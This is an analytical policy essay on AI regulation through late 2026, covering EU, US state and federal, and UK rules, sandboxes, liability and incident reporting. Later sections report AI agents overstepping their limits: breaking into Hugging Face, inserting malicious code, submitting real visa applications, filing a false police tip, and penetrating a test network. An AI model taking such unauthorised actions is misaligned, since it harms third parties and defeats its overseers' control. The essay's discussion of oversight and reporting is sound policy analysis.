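| Each country's AI sandbox | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Ban on "nudifier" tools | None | December 2026 |

The growth argument was partly right here, because a firm can waste a lot of money guessing what an unpublished standard will require. That justifies waiting for the standards, but it does not show that the duties themselves cost too much. Industry experts also help write the standards, so the firms that want more time have some influence over whether the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, firms will have the same case for another delay.

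The nudifier ban covers AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had flooded X with such images of women and children. This focusing event led legislators to add the ban to a bill meant mainly to ease the burden on companies. Legislators also cut the extra time companies would get to label AI-made content from six months to three, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They exempted machinery from the Act's direct application, and the Commission can instead add AI requirements under the existing machinery law.

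The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has bought itself time without fixing this. The wider campaign against red tape includes about a dozen bills in fields from defence to chemicals. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that many firms find the campaign too slow and complicated, while digital rights groups say it goes too far. One executive at the chemicals company INEOS said that the EU was "hardwired" to create rules and poor at removing them.

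### California and New York settle for less

California's SB 1047 would have covered AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in August 2024, after eight members of Congress had warned Governor Newsom that it could hurt the state's innovation economy. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

His veto message noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but the growth argument was not his main stated reason. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Less than two weeks earlier, at a technology conference, he had said he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect", especially on developers who release their models for anyone to use and modify.

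A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing a model | Banned if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report on each new model |
| Shutting a model down | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Developer's published safety plan must cover independent assessment |
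| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger |

Brookings, another Washington think tank, describes the published safety plan as the core of SB 53. In the plan, a large developer explains how it finds and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, so it singles out large models and companies at least as much as the bill Newsom rejected for doing so. It demands less of them, however. An expert group Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended transparency and incident reports, which gave him a reason to sign that did not depend on industry. When he signed the bill, he said the state could protect communities while the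 AI industry continued to thrive.

New York scaled back its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fine to $3 million and replace the ban with a requirement to publish safety plans. Hochul wanted New York to match California to create a common standard, though New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois passed its own bill in the spring of 2026, shortly before Congress received a federal draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

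All three state laws rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). So the states had begun to converge on rules for the most capable models without legislation from Congress.

### Attempts to stop the states

Congress first tried to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a large tax and spending bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Supporters said fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Attorneys general from both parties and many Republican governors objected, partly because the clause threatened state laws that protected children.

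Senators removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates their opposition, because Republican leaders had nearly agreed on a five-year version. The compromise failed when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had negotiated it, decided that it would leave children and musicians unprotected until Congress wrote its own law.

That autumn Republican leaders considered putting a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill. Opponents sent the leaders of both chambers a letter on 26 November, published by the Office of Doris Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman. The final bill left the ban out.

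On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. Its stated reason was that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". A president cannot preempt state law alone, so the order relied on lawsuits and money, and called for a bill that Congress could pass. Several House Democrats have proposed repealing the order, according to *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*, from Don Beyer's office.

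The White House set out its own plan for a federal law in March 2026. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because this is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, Biometric Update reports. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety.

In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would preempt some state AI laws in exchange for federal duties on developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety plans much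 like California's and could face fines of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

The draft would have cancelled some state laws without replacing them with equivalent federal rules. A paper from the Office of Lori Trahan (2026) gives two Californian examples. One law requires all developers to summarise the data they trained a model on, but the draft would have required this only of the largest. The other requires companies with over a million monthly users to mark AI-made images, audio and video, and the draft would have replaced part of it with voluntary standards.

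Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the AI safety campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework for the most advanced models, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

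In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would require independent assessments and let the commerce secretary suspend the development or release of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. California's law grants no such power, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a pro-technology think tank, describes it as unique to the bill.

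The FRONTIER Act still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September. A revised FRONTIER Act followed on 19 November. A separate SAFE AI Act, as outlined, would leave stronger state laws in force.

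### Sandboxes for AI

The AI Act requires every EU country to set up at least one AI sandbox. A firm that follows its agreed test plan in good faith is exempt from the Act's fines but must still compensate anyone it harms. British fintech firms tested products on similar terms. The Omnibus gave governments another year to open their sandboxes, so some may open only four months before the first high-risk duties apply, which is barely enough time for one ordinary British-style test.

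In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, proposed the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI firms ask the White House science office to waive or change federal rules for two years, renewable for up to ten years in total. If the agency responsible for a rule did not answer in time, the bill would treat its silence as consent. Cruz defended the bill on competitiveness grounds, naming China, and said that a sandbox was not a free pass because other laws would still apply. But ten years is twenty times the longest standard test in the British scheme, and a firm could build its whole business on a waiver of that length.

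Utah has run a narrower scheme since 2024. In January 2026, Politico reported, the state let the health company Doctronic use AI to renew some prescriptions without a doctor. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the company took out malpractice insurance that covered the AI. These conditions let the state notice errors early and gave patients someone to claim against.

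In October 2025, Britain proposed an AI Growth Lab, where firms could test AI under temporarily relaxed rules in fields such as health care and transport. Ministers said existing rules held innovators back. They also proposed that some protections, including workers' rights, could not be relaxed under the scheme. The Regulating for Growth Bill of 2026 would provide the legal powers for such trials.

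### Liability for harm caused by AI

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to help people sue over harm caused by AI. Victims often cannot see how a system reached its decision, so the directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of governments and Parliament agreeing on it.

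The Commission announced the directive's withdrawal the day after Vance's speech in Paris, and critics suspected American pressure. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied this to the *Financial Times* and said that the EU wanted to become more competitive by cutting bureaucracy. Her denial is credible because the Commission must have prepared its plans before Vance spoke. In giving it, she also publicly made the growth argument. The EU's new product liability rules still help victims of defective AI products. The withdrawn directive would have helped most when the product was not defective but a person or company had used AI carelessly.

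In 2025 US senators proposed both limiting and expanding AI developers' liability. In June Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed protecting developers from lawsuits over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, developers would have had to publish how they built and tested the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour, whereas Section 230 protects online platforms without requiring anything in return. Lummis argued that predictable rules would encourage better AI. In September Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a federal right to sue AI developers over defective products. Congress passed neither bill.

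Courts have meanwhile had to decide whether Section 230 covers AI. Cox and Wyden, who wrote it, have both said it should not protect text that a company's own chatbot produces, because the company helped create that text. Trahan plans a bill to make clear that companies can be responsible when their AI systems act harmfully, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Such a bill would help victims in a way the June draft did not, since the draft's fines would have gone to the government.

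### Britain relies on existing regulators

The British government decided in 2023 that its existing regulators should apply general principles, such as safety and fairness, to AI in their own fields. Its white paper warned that "new rigid and onerous legislative requirements" could hold back innovation. The United States had taken the same approach to genetic engineering, and the British version has the same weakness, since no existing regulator was responsible for general-purpose models that people use in every field.

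Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but it did not introduce a bill after winning the election. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies and wanted to stay close to the Trump administration. That report relies on unnamed Labour sources, so it is weaker evidence than a reason published by the government.

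In January 2025 UK ministers accepted a plan by the investor Matt Clifford that called for regulators to support AI as part of their growth duty and to report each year on how they had enabled growth through AI. Clifford suggested that if this was not enough, a central body could override regulators and license AI trials. Regulators have no matching duty to report the harm they have prevented.

### The case for light rules

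Supporters of light rules argue that developers do not make a separate model for each state, so the strictest state in effect decides for the other 49. Obernolte and Trahan, who want a federal safety law, argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI do not stop at state lines. Obernolte's office says that the FRONTIER Act would prevent a patchwork of state rules and give developers clear "rules of the road". Iacocca made a similar complaint to Nixon about thirty state laws on bumpers. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, supporters of the June draft expected consistent standards to help innovation more than a mixture of state laws would.

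Critics of state AI laws also argue that a start-up with ten employees cannot keep up with dozens of legislatures, while Google can hire lawyers in every state. They say a special law may punish the use of the technology rather than the harm, because laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products already apply to anyone who uses AI. They warn that a statute based on today's methods may soon be outdated.

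The argument about China concerns safety as well as growth. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". On this view, a rule that slows American developers also endangers safety, because it gives an authoritarian government more say over how the world uses AI.

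The argument about small firms holds for some laws, including California's law on training data, which covers developers of any size. It does not apply to the main duties in SB 53, which fall only on large companies. Wanting a single standard is also reasonable, but a federal minimum that let states go further would not provide one, and a federal maximum is worth accepting only if Congress sets it high enough. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to pass security assessments before offering many chatbots to the public. Those rules mostly serve censorship, but they mean that Chinese developers are regulated too. Abiri's doubts about how long any lead lasts also apply.

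### November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They planned bills to require independent tests of advanced AI and to settle when developers are liable, Claims Journal reported. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the vote. Investors feared that Congress would slow AI development, but they also doubted that the industry's huge spending would pay off, so the fall does not measure the expected cost of safety rules. Lower profits for AI companies would also not necessarily mean lower economic growth.

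Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland senator who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the Senate leadership, made AI part of his campaign. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he wants compulsory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and liability for developers. He cited recent cyber disruptions, although the government and the companies affected by November's outages had said there was no evidence of a cyberattack. AI models had by then carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, which were better evidence for his concern (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms*, 2026). Democrats were still debating how to act quickly, and one senator proposed a special committee (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026).

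A bill would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In September he had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". In early November, however, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

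In a Cato Institute commentary, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards light rules that address the main concerns. Ed Mills, a policy analyst quoted by Claims Journal, thinks legislation is more likely than people expect. He said Democrats could attach it to bills that Congress must pass every year, and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

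British Prime Minister Andy Burnham put human control of AI ahead of growth in a speech on 30 November, published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always stay in control. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

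In September a parliamentary committee asked for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Rules that bound every country would counter the competitiveness argument, as the treaty on CFCs did. But a British law would then have to wait for other countries, including the United States, whose president had rejected robust regulation eleven days earlier.

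## Which of the past remedies could work for advanced AI

Burnham's proposal depends on cooperation among governments that distrust one another. Abiri points out that Britain's 2023 AI safety summit ended with a declaration whose only binding commitment was to meet again. Most past safety rules began without a treaty, when one government acted first after an accident, a measurement, a lawsuit or a request from firms that wanted their rivals bound too. By the end of 2026, most of these pressures applied to advanced AI, though some were weak.

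### Accidents without casualties

In 2026, some AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) did things nobody had told them to do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI. Other agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

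*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in October. The company had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Officials processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

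Like the poisoned medicine of 1937, these incidents were easy to describe and had a traceable cause, but the developers held the records needed to trace it. The false tip went to the police in July, Anthropic noticed it in late September, and the police learned the truth in early October.

The White House reacted within hours of hearing about the visa applications. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had just set up, told developers to report incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its leaders said the process was "not optional" and that "innovation will never be an excuse for compromising national security". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the leaders did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to report an incident.

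A week later the federal standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices. So the incidents led an administration that had preferred self-regulation to demand reports, but they did not lead to a law requiring them.

### Who can measure the risk

Federal researchers could show, without the refiners' help, that lead from petrol was getting into people's blood. Testing an unreleased AI model requires the developer's cooperation, because the model runs on the developer's computers.

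Governments test models when developers cooperate. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. In April a model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. The December test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a criminal could do with the public version, but it gives ministers a measurement that does not come from a company.

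The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department. An Associated Press story published by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Many details of the government's wider safety process with the companies are confidential, according to Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. Legislators outside that process cannot easily check the government's or the companies' account of the risk.

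Reporting laws have not filled the gap. GovAI found that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that AI agents had broken into, and the developers' own announcements. Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU law does not require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn. The EU's reporting requirement also depends on an unclear definition of a serious incident, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

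### Investigators, courts and insurers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand records that companies would rather keep private. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that on 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also planned to make executives testify. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was.

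The FTC is relying on its old power over unfair or deceptive practices. That power fits a company that advertises a safeguard that does not work, but it fits less well when an unreleased model breaks into another business during a test, since the developer may have told consumers nothing false. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which promises that America will lead the world in the technology it oversees. The aims of these two roles may conflict, though nobody has shown that this has affected the investigation.

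Insurers pushed for airbags because they were paying for the injuries, but many are trying to avoid paying for harm from AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) found insurers preparing to exclude AI from their policies, and *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over what the new exclusions cover. Most insurers' policies do not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warning of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers adopted broad exclusions.

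Insurers that exclude a risk from their policies gain little from rules that reduce it, so they may not campaign for AI rules as they did for airbags. Exclusions could still put pressure on AI developers if customers ask the developers to cover the losses instead. But when insurers would not fully cover nuclear reactors, the nuclear industry asked Congress to cap its liability.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that the leading developers insure one another through a mutual insurer. Each would have money at stake in the others' conduct, and the insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. The fund that nuclear reactor owners must pay into after an accident works on a similar principle. However, the developers would own the insurer that polices them, and a flaw common to several models could lead to claims against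 all its members at once.

### Firms and markets that might want rules

At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 3 December, Trump's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of its goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

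The accord is not binding, so a company may pay for auditors while a rival does not. That company has a reason to want a law that covers both, as American makers of CFCs did, though it will probably want the law to require no more than the company already does. It would have less reason to want a law if the government let the industry set up its own standards body, an option Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

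A strict testing rule in a large market such as California or Europe could also protect people elsewhere, because a developer can test a model once and sell it everywhere. Incident reports are different because they go only to the authority that demands them, much as American inspectors once checked for worms only in pork bound for certain countries. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance around the world. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts, but federal preemption could take away their power to do so. Strict markets also have little influence over models that a government buys for its own armed forces.

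### What is different about AI

The rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts took fifteen years to go from its first proposal to the version that lasted. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that people can solve, in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard version. That rise took eight months, half as long as the EU's 16-month postponement of its rules for AI used in decisions such as hiring.

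The comparison supports the warning that detailed rules soon go out of date, although a reasoning test does not measure danger and some dangers will grow more slowly than test scores. It also strengthens the case against postponement, because the models can change a great deal during the delay. Duties to report incidents, give testers access and be able to shut a system down should stay useful longer than rules about a particular design.

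Governments also learned from repeated accidents. The steamboat laws improved over 33 years because boilers kept exploding and people worked out why. Abiri fears that advanced AI will help small groups make biological weapons, and that developers will later release systems they cannot control. A first disaster of that kind might be too large to learn from. Sceptics can reply that nobody has seen such a disaster, and that rules against imagined harms have drawbacks too, as the drug delays after 1962 showed. Collecting evidence from small failures makes sense on either view.

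Iacocca worried about losing car sales to Japan, but American officials worry that China will use AI in a war. A president may therefore be less willing to accept a weaker army than a smaller share of the car market.

### Whether speed makes a country safer

Newer evidence bears on all three of Abiri's conditions for dropping AI rules: a lasting lead, faster development and greater security.

Abiri's figures on how long a lead lasts are striking but old. In 2023 the best American models were 17.5 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese ones on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 24.3 points ahead on a mathematics test. A year later the gaps were 0.3 and 1.6 points, although American AI companies had attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2024. Abiri attributes the narrowing to cheaper training, openly published models, leaks, and researchers who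 take what they know to new employers.

Those tests probably understate the American lead, because the measured gap shrinks when the best models are close to full marks. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the strongest American ones on sale, and American companies were holding back better ones. If scores can rise from almost nothing to 79 per cent in eight months, even a country four months behind may have much weaker models. Abiri concedes that dropping rules could be rational if a year's lead brought decisive benefits.

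The evidence on whether rules slow developers is mixed. Abiri reports that the Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. Approval before release can therefore take about as long as the lead a developer might lose by waiting. But approval can become faster. The median review time for new American drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms began in 1992.

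Abiri also accepts that bad rules are expensive, and cites research that American bank rules adopted after 2008 raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. The cost of an AI rule depends on what it requires. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident takes staff time but does not delay a release, while getting a licence does. Industry warnings about licensing are therefore weak arguments against reporting.

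The claim that getting ahead makes a country safer is the hardest to settle. Supporters argue that overwhelming strength deters attack. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in 2018 that whoever led in AI would gain compounding advantages. Abiri replies that rivals will soon have the same dangerous tools, so a country that races without safeguards takes on a lasting risk in return for a brief advantage.

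The British hacking test supports arguments on both sides. A government that is first to have a model like the one tested can find and repair weaknesses in its own networks before an enemy attacks them, but it loses that advantage if someone steals the model. The competitiveness argument therefore supports requiring developers to protect their models from theft, because this would help preserve a lead.

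### Designs and their costs

**Near-miss reporting.** NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that break the limits set for it. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The history of steamboat inspection supports collecting near-miss reports, because the first inspectors did not know what to look for. GovAI proposes making these reports compulsory, including for events during training and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of serious near misses.

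The main drawback of incident reporting is legal risk. Plaintiffs and prosecutors can use a candid report to show what engineers knew and when, as Hoefer warns, so companies have a reason to write vague ones. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which protect those who report early. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software company's blog post and a weak source, claims that the task force urged agencies in November to limit AI companies' liability for 12 months if they reported incidents. A safe harbour could reduce official penalties without blocking victims' lawsuits, and a company that hid an incident should lose that protection. Section 230 shows what can happen when companies are protected from liability without having to do much in return.

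The steamboat inspectors of 1838 were paid by the owners whose boats they inspected, and Boeing employees did much of the FAA's checking of the 737 MAX. Auditors hired by AI developers will also depend on the firms they judge for information and future work. To make auditors more independent, a regulator could choose them and collect their fees from the developers. Qualified auditors would still be scarce because many people with the right skills work for the developers, and giving more outsiders access to a model would give spies more possible ways to reach it.

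**A regulator with no duty to promote the industry.** The Atomic Energy Commission and Japan's nuclear agency are the best reasons for separating regulation from promotion. The American AI testing centre has "Advancing Innovation" in its name and sits in a department that promotes American business. Making the regulator a separate agency would not be enough. Britain's FSA was outside the Treasury and still tried to reassure the prime minister. The regulator would also need secure funding and a duty to publish its findings, except for details that would help an attacker. Critics would fear that it would be too cautious, as they believe the NRC is, so Congress could give it deadlines and the staff to meet them.

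**Exemptions that expire.** Congress improved the nuclear liability law when it had to renew it, while Section 230 has no end date. An AI exemption should be short, since a ten-year waiver would outlast many generations of models. Deadlines are easy to move, as the airbag rule shows, so a law could make the full rule apply automatically unless legislators vote to extend the exemption. Expiry dates can also end useful laws. In November, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks was close to expiring while the task force was discussing how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

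**Drafts prepared before an incident.** After thalidomide, Congress quickly passed a bill that a senator had written mainly about drug prices, because it was the one available. Several AI bills are available now. Their sponsors can check them against the incidents of 2026 by asking whether each bill would have required a report on the Hugging Face breach, and who would have investigated it. California's law would have failed that test. After an AI incident, a frightened Congress might pass a draft whole, including provisions that nobody had examined closely. Committees could reduce that risk by holding hearings on the drafts now.
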